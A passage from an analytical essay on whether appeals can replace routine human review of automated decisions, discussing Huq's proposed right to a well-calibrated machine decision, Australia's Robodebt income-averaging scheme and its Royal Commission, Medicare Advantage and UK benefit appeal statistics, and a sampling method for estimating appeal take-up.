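The appeal rate limits the result more than anything else. Even perfect notices and perfect reviewers would raise the total only to 1,500, half of what routine review catches. Appeals can't match routine review in the last row because 30 per cent of wronged people don't understand the notice and a fifth of well-founded appeals fail, so appeals could correct at most 56 per cent of errors even if everyone who understood the notice appealed. But if caseworkers mostly confirm what the software proposes, as in the row where they catch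 10 per cent of errors, appeals would match review at a rate only slightly higher than the one assumed.

The efficiency of appeals relative to routine review depends on how often the software is wrong. If only 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, and people with correct decisions appeal as often as before, routine review takes about 111 staff hours per correction and appeals take about 50. If 30 per cent are wrong, the two methods take about the same time. Appeals are therefore most attractive for accurate systems, provided the organisation has some evidence of accuracy other than a low number of complaints.

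The comparison so far has been between appeals alone and review alone, but people can usually appeal a decision that a caseworker has checked. If the appeal rate stayed the same, appeals would correct another 588 of the 7,000 errors that caseworkers missed, for a total of 3,588. An agency that has both safeguards and drops routine review would go from 3,588 corrections to 840.

These figures also measure errors rather than losses. If the people who lose the most money are more likely to appeal, appeals correct a larger share of the losses than of the errors. But delay favors routine review, which prevents losses that an appeal can only repair later.

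### Fixing the software instead

If the agency in the example cut its software's error rate from 10 per cent to 7, it would prevent as many errors as routine review catches. A cut to just under 9.2 per cent would prevent as many as the whole appeals system corrects. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the law should favour this kind of improvement, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one.

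In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about a fifth of the people it rates at 20 per cent risk of default do default. Huq's right also requires that the tool avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards of performance and respect due process, privacy and equality. In Psyche's version of the argument, auditors or an ombudsman would enforce the right. *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq's companion article, combines regulation in advance with lawsuits on behalf of groups.

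Huq begins with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she sought federal housing assistance. An official who looked into the result found the error. Huq rejects a right to appeal, even one limited to people whom the machine has refused, although cases like Taylor's seem to call for one. Wealth, knowledge and social class are probably better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Reviewers cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones, and some undeserving people will win benefits that could have gone to someone in need. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, an appellant's new reasons may be irrelevant. And if the tool keeps missing something important, correcting one case at a time may delay a repair that would help everyone.

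Evidence from property tax appeals partly supports the point about wealth. *Fairness Drift* (2026), a study of an algorithmic reform of home valuations in Cook County, Illinois, finds that appeals and the resulting reductions rise steeply with home value. However, appeals did not cancel the reform's benefits. Regressivity fell as much in the values used for the final tax bills as in the values first sent to owners.

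Huq's worry about undeserving winners is a stronger objection to routine review than to appeals. In the worked example, reviewers who wrongly granted a tenth of the unfounded appeals would create 180 new errors but still reduce the total number of errors by 660. Routine reviewers would create as many new errors by wrongly changing only 0.2 per cent of the 90,000 correct decisions they look at.

The argument about fixed rules is weaker. A rule that decides cases by monthly earnings doesn't ensure that the agency has the right figure. Huq acknowledges that records can be wrong, but much of the evidence against human review concerns prediction, such as probation officers overriding risk scores. An appellant with payslips, by contrast, is proving something that has already happened. An auditor who checks the software may never learn that she didn't work for the employer.

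A good system can still be wrong about someone, and Huq's right would not necessarily help that person. Huang and Grote distinguish the justification for using a model on a whole population from a person's grounds for contesting one result. Experts can establish the first from the model's track record. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how far they are tailored to the individual, how uncertain they are and how much harm they may do. Huq replies that an error alone doesn't establish a wrong, since criminal trials also tolerate some mistaken convictions. But people convicted by mistake can appeal, and improving the background check for later applicants would not by itself have given Taylor her housing.

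Scholars also disagree about whether human failings support machine decisions at all. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that comparing human and machine flaws leaves out. Coglianese (2024), in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, endorses Huq's proposal and notes that some people prefer automated processes. Customers who have used eBay's automated dispute resolution tool are more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute.

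The practical difficulty is getting organisations to reveal their errors. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that claims that disclosure would expose trade secrets or let people game the system can hide bias and inefficiency. They propose that uneven error rates should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. Michigan's agency had an obvious reason not to look closely at its errors, because its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million as the number of fraud flags grew.

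Huq's proposal is therefore strongest against shared faults and poor predictions, which individual appeals handle badly. It does not support replacing routine review with appeals, because Huq argues against relying on either.

### A short test for sorting decisions

An organisation can turn the conditions into six questions about a proposed substitution:

1. Does everyone the decision could harm receive notice of it?
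2. Can they recognise an error from facts they know or can see?
3. Is a challenge worth bringing for someone with little money or time?
4. Can a reviewer settle the dispute using a clear rule and available evidence?
5. Would a successful appeal undo the whole loss, including the loss from waiting?
6. Does someone independently test the software for faults that affect many people?

If any answer is no for a substantial share of the people affected, appeals are not yet an adequate replacement. If every answer is yes, the organisation should estimate the three probabilities and compare their product with the share of errors that routine review catches.

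The notice for a £60 parking fine issued by camera goes to the car's registered keeper, who probably knows whether she paid or had already sold the car. A photograph and a payment record can settle most disputes, and if the council suspends collection while it decides, a successful appeal removes the whole fine. The case is weakest on the third question if the fine drops to £30 for prompt payment and anyone who challenges it loses the discount. A driver with an even chance of winning would then pay £30 on average if she appealed and £30 if she didn't, so she has no financial reason to spend time on an appeal. The fine is a good candidate for appeal on request if the council preserves the discount during a challenge and tests its cameras.

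Appeal can't replace review of the benefit cancellation as long as the payment stops at once. The claimant can recognise the other woman's wages and prove her case with payslips, but arrears paid three months later won't undo an eviction. She might also miss an error in the agency's formula. The agency should keep a human check before it cancels a benefit unless it continues payments during appeals and has evidence that enough wronged claimants appeal.

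The two main errors in loan refusals, false records and mistaken forecasts, need different safeguards. Appeals work well for false records, particularly if the lender shows applicants the data it used. Better still, it can ask them to confirm the data before it decides, as Huang and Grote suggest. Applicants will find a mistaken forecast much harder to contest, but a loan officer who checks every refusal may not know who would have repaid either. Testing the model against actual repayments is a better safeguard against mistaken forecasts. The lender normally sees repayments only from people it approved, so to find out how many good borrowers it turns away, it would have to lend to a small random sample of those it would otherwise refuse.

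## Robodebt: a scheme checked mainly by appeals

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software compared benefit records with tax records and turned many of the differences into debts, mostly without investigation by staff. People who disagreed could send in evidence and, if that failed, appeal. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney is a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard the appeals, and he ruled against the scheme five times in 2017.

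### From a mismatch to a debt

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 files that looked most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. They could raise a debt only after these steps.

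The government replaced this procedure in its May 2015 budget, in a package it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to the overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department compared the income that each employer had reported to the tax office with what the recipient had declared to Centrelink. If the figures differed, it wrote to the recipient and asked them to explain the difference online.

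The software then applied income averaging to people who did not reply, who agreed with the employer's figure or whose evidence did not explain the difference. It divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. It recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the averaged figure was high enough to reduce the benefit. The department claimed the total as a debt and could add a 10 per cent penalty. It could then deduct the money from current benefits, take the person's tax refund or send in debt collectors.

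Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they are out of work. Staff seldom used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. Robodebt averaged the income of anyone who did not prove that it varied.

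### How averaging creates a debt

A simplified benefit, for example, might pay $500 a fortnight. Recipients could earn up to $100 a fortnight and still get the full payment, and each dollar above that would reduce the payment by 50 cents.

A man loses his job just before the financial year begins in July. He earns nothing for 13 fortnights and receives $6,500 in benefit. At the end of December he finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of June. He has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

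His employer tells the tax office that it paid him $26,000 that year but does not give exact dates. The software spreads the money over 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight he was out of work.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights out of work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit he received | $500 | None claimed |
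| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $50 | None claimed |
| Alleged overpayment | $450 | $0 |

The alleged debt is 13 times $450, or $5,850, and the penalty raises it to $6,435. The department would demand back nearly everything he received while unemployed. Averaging also halves his apparent earnings in the months he worked, but he claimed no benefit then, so nothing offsets the debt.

The employer's total is correct, so he could truthfully confirm it online, but the software would then average it and produce this debt. The department did not warn people that this would happen. To disprove the debt, he would need pay records from as long as five years earlier, although Centrelink's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business.

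Irregular earnings are common among people who claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. The Attorney-General's Department notes that in a 2014 analysis, just over 95 per cent of the debts Human Services calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff calculated manually.

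### Twenty thousand letters a week

The department tested the procedure on 2,600 people in mid-2015. About 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, which under the new rules meant that their income would be averaged. The department went ahead anyway. In September 2016, after a trial of the online system with about 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 letters a week.

Carney compares 20,000 automated debts a week with 20,000 manual debts a year. The figures in the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times are for letters and reviewed files, not all of which led to debts. Either way, the department was opening about 50 times as many cases as before. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

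Many of these people had moved since they last claimed. Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address for Deanna Amato, whose court case later helped end the scheme. The agency averaged her income over three months of 2011–12 and claimed she owed $2,754. She first heard of the debt when it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*.

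Some people cleared themselves before any debt arose. The department said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt once it finished the review. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent an error rate. It could equally be read as evidence that the chance to respond worked for some people, though it does not show how many of the 80 per cent really owed the money.

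### Why appeals did not stop it

Anyone who wanted to challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the independent body that heard benefit appeals, first had to go through two internal reviews. The original decision-maker reconsidered the debt, and then an authorised review officer reviewed it. The law required only the second review, but the department required both. The department aims to finish internal reviews within 49 days, but Carney notes that they can take much longer.

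People also needed a formal final decision from the department before they could go to the tribunal. Carney reports that the department deliberately refused to make one, or delayed if the person pressed for it. Without a formal decision, people received no notice of their right to external review and could not use it, so they could only keep arguing with the department or give up.

Carney calculated that about one debt in 2,000 reached external review. A class action settlement had established how many debts were faulty, but the number of tribunal cases was harder to find because the department had never labelled them as robodebts. Someone had to search the debt files by hand for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which suggested averaging because most recipients' real earnings fluctuate. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists a table of these tribunal decisions among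 its exhibits.

The same search was not feasible for internal reviews. Nobody knows how many people asked for one and lost, or how many did not go on to the tribunal afterwards. The one-in-2,000 figure therefore does not measure overall take-up, because it excludes people who challenged a debt only inside the department.

People who reached the tribunal usually won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 decisions in which the tribunal did not accept averaged debts as accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging. On those figures the department lost 79 per cent of these cases, although some of the people who won may still have owed a smaller amount once staff had obtained their real earnings. The figures also suggest that about one debt in 1,500 reached the tribunal, somewhat more than Carney estimates. The earlier worked example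 used almost the same success rate but an appeal rate of about one in ten wronged people.

Carney counts roughly 210 first-tier rulings that found the scheme unlawful, and the government did not appeal against any of them. The next government's minister for government services gave a higher figure, 424, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The figures may differ because the higher one includes decisions that rejected the evidence for a single debt without ruling on the scheme.

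The government kept these rulings out of public view by not appealing them. The tribunal's first tier heard benefit cases in private and did not publish its decisions, while an appeal to the second tier would have led to a public hearing and ruling. In evidence reported by the Goulburn Post, Carney said the department had commonly appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. While the scheme was still running, he wrote on Austaxpolicy that the only second-tier decision so far had come from a recipient's appeal. He also said the tribunal had asked the department in early 2017 to set out its legal argument and had received none that supported the scheme.

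The department did what the tribunal ordered in each case and went on averaging everyone else's income. The manager of its appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read the first of Carney's rulings, from March 2017. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her explanation that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Robodebt cases were only about 1 per cent of the first tier's social security work, so their number alone would not have attracted attention. But by May 2017 the department's chief lawyer had a summary of the March ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

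### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Holmes concluded that Human Services should have referred the tribunal's rulings to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and had a legal duty to give due regard to relevant decisions. Social Services could then have considered an appeal. Holmes also found that Human Services should not have disregarded the rulings and kept averaging.

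The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have examined Robodebt as a whole without waiting for individual appeals. He opened an investigation in early 2017 and asked about the scheme's legal basis. Lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the department at first withheld that advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, officials handed it over and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the concern.

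The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality in his April 2017 report, which concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Ministers cited this conclusion for the next two years as proof that the scheme was sound. His office raised the question of legality again in 2018, but Human Services dissuaded it from mentioning the question in its next report. Holmes found that officials had deliberately misled the Ombudsman. Carney adds that the office had strong powers it did not use.

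The scheme was hardest on people who were least able to respond. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, although many recipients lacked the means or ability to use an online system. By July 2017 the Minister for Human Services knew of at least two people who had died by suicide and whose families regarded the scheme as a factor. The department had known since 2015 that one of them had depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. Holmes found that his file should have carried a vulnerability indicator, which alerts staff that a person may need different treatment.

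Four recommendations in the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this problem. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, should record any circumstances that affect a person's ability to deal with a compliance check, and should not let vulnerability indicators expire automatically. It should document who it intends to exclude from such checks. It should work out with advocacy groups, before starting a new programme, which recipients may have difficulty and how it will deal with them.

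Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It also provides that wherever agencies automate decisions, the people affected should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, both for technical problems and for fairness, bias and ease of use.

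Together, the two recommendations propose something closer to appeal on request, with public explanation and independent auditing. Neither requires a person to check each decision before it takes effect. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023), but Carney finds limited progress on transparency. A change to privacy law that starts on 10 December 2026 may require agencies to disclose that they automate decisions, but not how the systems work.

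### Would human review have prevented it?

Many people took Robodebt as proof that automated decisions need a human check. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The procedure that Robodebt replaced supports this reading. If a caseworker had asked the man in the example for his start date, or obtained it from his employer, the debt would have disappeared. The 2014 comparison also supports it, since averaging hardly ever produced the amount that staff calculated by hand.

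Good evidence supports a different reading, that the main causes were an unlawful rule and officials who protected it. Averaging continued even though people took part in Robodebt at several stages. In July 2015, before the online system existed, the department began a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data if the recipient did not respond. The use of averaging rose sharply. In 2017 the minister required a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt, but left averaging in place.

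Independent reviewers could also accept averaging. According to the Royal Commission, the 114 tribunal decisions in favour of averaging did not consider the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful. Averaging may have been reasonable in some of those cases, if the person's income was steady. But tribunal members were more independent than a caseworker with a weekly target, and a fifth of their decisions still favoured the department.

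One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, recognised that the new process did not collect the information staff needed to calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and the help desk in early 2016, then more senior managers, and in January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who Holmes found failed to engage with her concerns. Staff like Taylor could see the fault from ordinary casework but had no power to change the rule.

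Bad faith explains the scheme's persistence better than its origin. Holmes found no evidence that the two officials who developed the idea, neither of them a lawyer, knew at the time that this use of averaging was unlawful. The proposal that later went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and promised that the method of assessing income would not change. Holmes concluded that one senior official had meant to mislead ministers. In August 2018 outside solicitors advised Social Services in draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

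But illegality cannot be the whole explanation. Carney imagines a future scheme that is lawful but otherwise identical to Robodebt. Its debts would be just as false, but a court could not stop it on the legal ground that ended Robodebt. If Parliament had authorised averaging in 2015, the man in the example would still have received a bill for $6,435 and would have had a weaker case on appeal.

Routine human review would have prevented most of the false debts if reviewers had investigated each one, but probably very few if they had only confirmed the software's calculation. An official who investigated would have found out when the man started work, while one who only checked that $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000 would have approved the debt.

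The scheme also could not have run at anything like its planned size if staff had investigated each case. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken staff 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 files a year. The department had previously pursued only the files most likely to contain large overpayments. The budgeted savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, so investigating each one would have forced the government to pursue far fewer people. Because routine review is expensive, it can protect people by limiting how many cases a government pursues, as well as by making decisions more accurate. A comparison of error rates leaves out the first benefit.

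Robodebt shows that a right to appeal is not enough by itself. It is weaker evidence against a well-designed appeal system, because the scheme lacked most of what the substitution claim counts as good design. It did have a tribunal that could set debts aside, and the tribunal worked fairly well for the few people who reached it. The case does not show how many errors a better system would have corrected.

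The appeals exposed the fault early, with Carney's first ruling coming about six months after the full launch. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* notes that the Royal Commission drew attention to systemic failures in how agencies dealt with such rulings. The department opened roughly 220,000 reviews under the first online version of the scheme and another 929,000 under later versions from early 2017. It could have avoided most of the harm from those later reviews by accepting the ruling and ending its use of averaging. It did not stop until November 2019, after two recipients had taken their cases to the Federal Court.

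## Measuring who appeals and who does not

About one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached external review. That figure is alarming only because litigation established that the debts had no legal basis. An organisation that doesn't know which of its decisions are wrong can't interpret a count of appeals, since people stay silent both when a decision is right and when they can't manage to challenge a wrong one. It needs to know take-up, the share of people with a wrong decision who appeal, separately for people on low incomes, disabled people, people who struggle with the language of the notice and people without internet access.

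### Four million refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Its private plans, called Medicare Advantage, require doctors to get approval, known as prior authorization, before giving certain treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

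These figures put a floor under the share of refusals that could not survive a challenge:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

Insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9.3 per cent of the total, so at least that many were reversible. If the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed were as likely to be reversed as those that were appealed, the reversible share would be 80.7 per cent, or about 3.3 million. The share could in theory be even higher, but people with strong cases are normally more likely to appeal, so 81 per cent is a reasonable ceiling.

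The published figures allow an equally wide range for take-up, the share of people with a good case who appealed. Take-up was 100 per cent if the reversed refusals were the only wrong ones, and 11.5 per cent if 80.7 per cent of all refusals were wrong.

A reversal does not prove that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied on appeal. The insurers also do not have to report whether software or a person refused each request, so the figures are of little use for judging how accurate automated refusals are.

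Federal inspectors narrowed the range by examining refusals that nobody had appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and doctors reassessed 247 of the prior authorization cases. The inspectors estimated that 13.3 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent. That comes to 1,631 such refusals in one week. The inspectors did not establish that all of these refusals were improper, because they could not always tell whether the insurers' own extra criteria were permissible.

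Within three months the insurers had reversed an estimated 343 of the 1,631 wrong refusals, mostly after appeals. They reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone had appealed, so take-up over those three months was at most about 21 per cent. The estimate comes from a handful of sampled cases and could be off by half or more, but it is a far better guide to take-up than a count of appeals.

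Doctors' offices can bring these appeals for their patients. A benefit claimant who has to act alone will probably do worse.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

In 2019 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, while the inspectors found about 13 per cent of all refusals wrong. The figures differ because patients and doctors tended to appeal the stronger cases, as Shavell's theory predicts. Across Medicare Advantage, they appealed 7.5 per cent of that year's refusals, compared with up to a fifth of the wrong ones in the inspectors' sample. They still did not appeal most of the wrong refusals.

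New documents probably also explain part of the gap. The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million refusals on appeal in 2018, or 5.7 per cent. In the 2019 sample, refusals that were both wrong and reversed made up 2.8 per cent of the total. Insurers may have made some of the other reversals after receiving evidence they had not seen the first time, although the sample is too small to be sure.

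Appeal rates and overturn rates can occur in almost any combination. The table uses KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) provides the figures for insurance that people buy through the federal website HealthCare.gov. The last column is the product of the two before it.

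| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

People seldom appealed refusals of medical equipment but usually won when they did, so many people with good cases may never have appealed. HealthCare.gov customers appealed even less often and usually lost. Those who did not appeal may often have had good reason. The refusals concern bills for treatment that patients had already received, and a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information. A provider can often fix such a problem by sending a new claim, and the first claim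 still counts as refused even if the insurer pays the second.

A low appeal rate is not evidence that people are satisfied, because they may not know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, 51 per cent of insured adults were unsure whether they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and another 9 per cent believed they could not. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, appeal rates ran from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. CVS may have refused more requests it should have approved, or it may have made appealing easier, so a high rate does not prove that an organisation makes more mistakes.

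The measured appeal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal and as an appeal. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports a survey of 4,589 privately insured working-age adults, conducted between July and October 2025. About half of those who reported a refusal, for themselves or a family member, said they had challenged it. That is more than a hundred times the rate in the HealthCare.gov data. The survey asked about care that a doctor had recommended, which leaves out most duplicates and coding errors, and respondents may have counted a complaint by phone as a challenge. An organisation should therefore define both terms before comparing its appeal rate with others.

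### Reasons for staying silent

Research on administrative burden helps explain why people with good grounds do not appeal. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) defines learning costs as those that come from finding out that a service exists and what it requires, compliance costs as the time and effort that paperwork and other demands take, and psychological costs as people's emotional responses to dealing with the state.

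*PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), a study for the Department for Work and Pensions, reports interviews with 37 claimants of Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit. The interviews were about the internal review that claimants must request before they can appeal, and 20 of the 37 had not requested one. Some of the 20 could not remember reading anything in the decision letter about how to dispute it. Others were exhausted after applying. One expected a challenge to be harder than the application because "it's a fight". Among those who did request a review, one spent about an hour and 45 minutes trying to get through by telephone, and another had to go into work while ill to print the form.

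Several people in the study did not ask for a review because they were content with their award. A few of those who did ask mainly wanted to complain about how the department had treated them. Counting who asked and who did not therefore does not show exactly how many people wanted or expected a different decision.

The belief that appealing is pointless concerns what an appeal might gain, so it does not fit neatly among the three costs. It came up in the DWP interviews, and many people in the Commonwealth Fund survey gave it as a reason for not appealing. Others doubted that they had a right to appeal or did not know whom to contact. Simpler forms would do little for people who expect to lose. If that expectation is wrong, as it probably is for many Medicare Advantage patients, telling people how often appeals succeed might help more.

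People also expect appeals to private companies to be futile. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed 519 social media users whose posts or accounts had been moderated. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) reports that 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal did not know how, and some did not think the platform would reply. These doubts had some basis, since users complained of platforms that offered an appeal without instructions or never answered it. People who answer a survey about moderation are probably more willing to complain than most, so ordinary users may appeal less.

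### Drop-out at compulsory internal review

Since 2013, most British benefit claimants have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider a decision before they can appeal to the independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial PIP decisions from January 2021 to December 2025 through both stages. Officials make these decisions after a health assessment, so the figures show how people respond to decisions but do not measure the accuracy of software.

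Claimants asked for an internal review of 20 per cent of the decisions. Of the reviews the department completed, 16 per cent changed the award and 34 per cent led to an appeal, so at least half ended with neither. The tribunal found for the claimant in 65 per cent of the cases it heard. The department conceded 19 per cent of appeals before the hearing, and an overturn rate that counts only hearings leaves those out.

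Nobody knows how many of the 50 would have won. Most would have if their cases were as strong as those of the people who went on, but few would have if they stopped because the review convinced them. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, gives an older and higher figure, with 46 per cent of claimants whose award was unchanged after review between 2013 and 2020 going on to appeal. The department's 34 per cent has a different base because it also includes claimants who gained something from the review, and they had less reason to continue.

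Some people drop out before they are counted in the statistics. Under departmental guidance from April 2023, someone who asked for a review of a decision on attendance allowance, the main disability benefit for people over pension age, first received an "explanation call". *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024* (2024), a briefing by the Child Poverty Action Group, describes how an official repeated the reasons for the decision and asked whether the claimant now accepted it. If the claimant said yes, the department registered no review and usually sent nothing in writing about appeal rights.

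Two claimants with sight loss nearly lost their challenges after calls with the department. One told the official that there seemed no point in a review. The other was confused by the call, and the department treated her request as withdrawn. Advisers from the charity RNIB pressed both cases, and both claimants won the benefit on appeal. As a campaign group, RNIB naturally picks striking cases, so these two cannot show how often such calls stopped a good claim. But an organisation should count requests on the day they arrive, because if it starts counting only when it registers a review, it will miss everyone its staff have talked out of one.

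### Where the evidence on vulnerable groups is thin

Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* that burdens are a key source of inequality in access to public services. This is probably true of appeals too, as property tax appeals in Cook County suggest, since they rise steeply with home value. But hardly any of the figures in this section can establish who drops out.

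Insurers report Medicare Advantage appeals by contract, with no breakdown by patients' income, disability or language. The Commonwealth Fund's interviewers worked in English and Spanish, so people who speak neither well are largely missing from the survey. The DWP researchers spoke to people who needed interpreters. Some had relied on translation apps or relatives to understand the decision letter, while others challenged the result because the interpreter line had failed at their assessment. Language difficulties can evidently deter people from challenging a decision or prompt them to. The study found no differences between subgroups in what people expected of a review, but each subgroup had between three and seven interviewees, far too few to detect any.

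People who cannot cope with a decision letter are also unlikely to answer a survey or agree to an interview, so studies of non-appeal probably underrepresent the people researchers most need to reach.

### Estimating take-up from a random sample

An organisation can measure take-up directly by adapting what the federal inspectors did:

1. Choose a period for which the deadline to appeal has passed, and separate the adverse decisions that people appealed from those they did not.
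2. Draw a random sample of the unappealed decisions from each group of interest, taking enough from small groups to give a usable estimate.
3. Have people who took no part in the original decisions decide the cases afresh. Mix in some favourable decisions, so that reviewers cannot tell which way each case went.
4. Judge the appealed decisions by the same standard instead of relying on the number of reversals.
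5. Multiply the share of errors in each sample by the number of unappealed decisions in that group.

Take-up in each group is then:

take-up = well-founded appeals ÷ (well-founded appeals + estimated wrong decisions that nobody appealed)

Suppose a benefits agency stops 10,000 payments, 2,000 of them to people without internet access. Suppose also that appeal reviewers reverse every wrong decision they see and no others. The numbers below are invented.

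| | With internet access | Without internet access | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Well-founded appeals | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Decisions nobody appealed | 7,550 | 1,950 | 9,500 |
| Sampled and decided afresh | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found wrong in the sample | 16 (8%) | 36 (18%) | 52 |
| Estimated wrong and unappealed | 604 | 351 | 955 |
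| Take-up | 31% | 8% | 24% |

The agency wrongs people without internet access almost twice as often as people with it, and those without it are about a quarter as likely to appeal when wronged. If the agency looked only at appeals, it might conclude that it treated both groups alike, because the overturn rate is 60 per cent in each. The overall error rate is 12.6 per cent, about a fifth of the overturn rate.

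The agency has to work out the errors for each group before adding them up. If it pooled the samples and divided 52 by 400, it would get an error rate of 13 per cent for unappealed decisions instead of the correct 10 per cent, because the pooled sample contains far too many people without internet access.

With samples of 200, sampling error means that take-up could be anywhere from about 23 to 46 per cent in the first group and from 6 to 11 per cent in the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the agency can be fairly confident that the difference is real.

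The reviewer making the fresh decision has to look beyond the file. The inspectors worked from medical records, which usually contain what a doctor needs to judge a treatment. A benefit file may contain a false record that looks genuine, so the reviewer should phone the claimant and ask for payslips. In the same call, the reviewer can ask whether she received the letter, whether she understood it and why she did not appeal. The answers distinguish people who did not understand the letter from people who understood it and gave up, which matters because the two problems need different remedies.

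The people who do not answer may well be the same people who never opened the letter, so leaving them out would probably make take-up look better than it is. The agency can instead calculate the result twice, first treating all the decisions about them as correct and then treating them all as wrong. Suppose reviewers could not reach 30 of the 200 people without internet access, and the table counts the decisions about those 30 as correct. If all 30 decisions were wrong, the error rate in that sample would rise from 18 to 33 per cent and take-up would fall from 8 to about 4.5 per cent.

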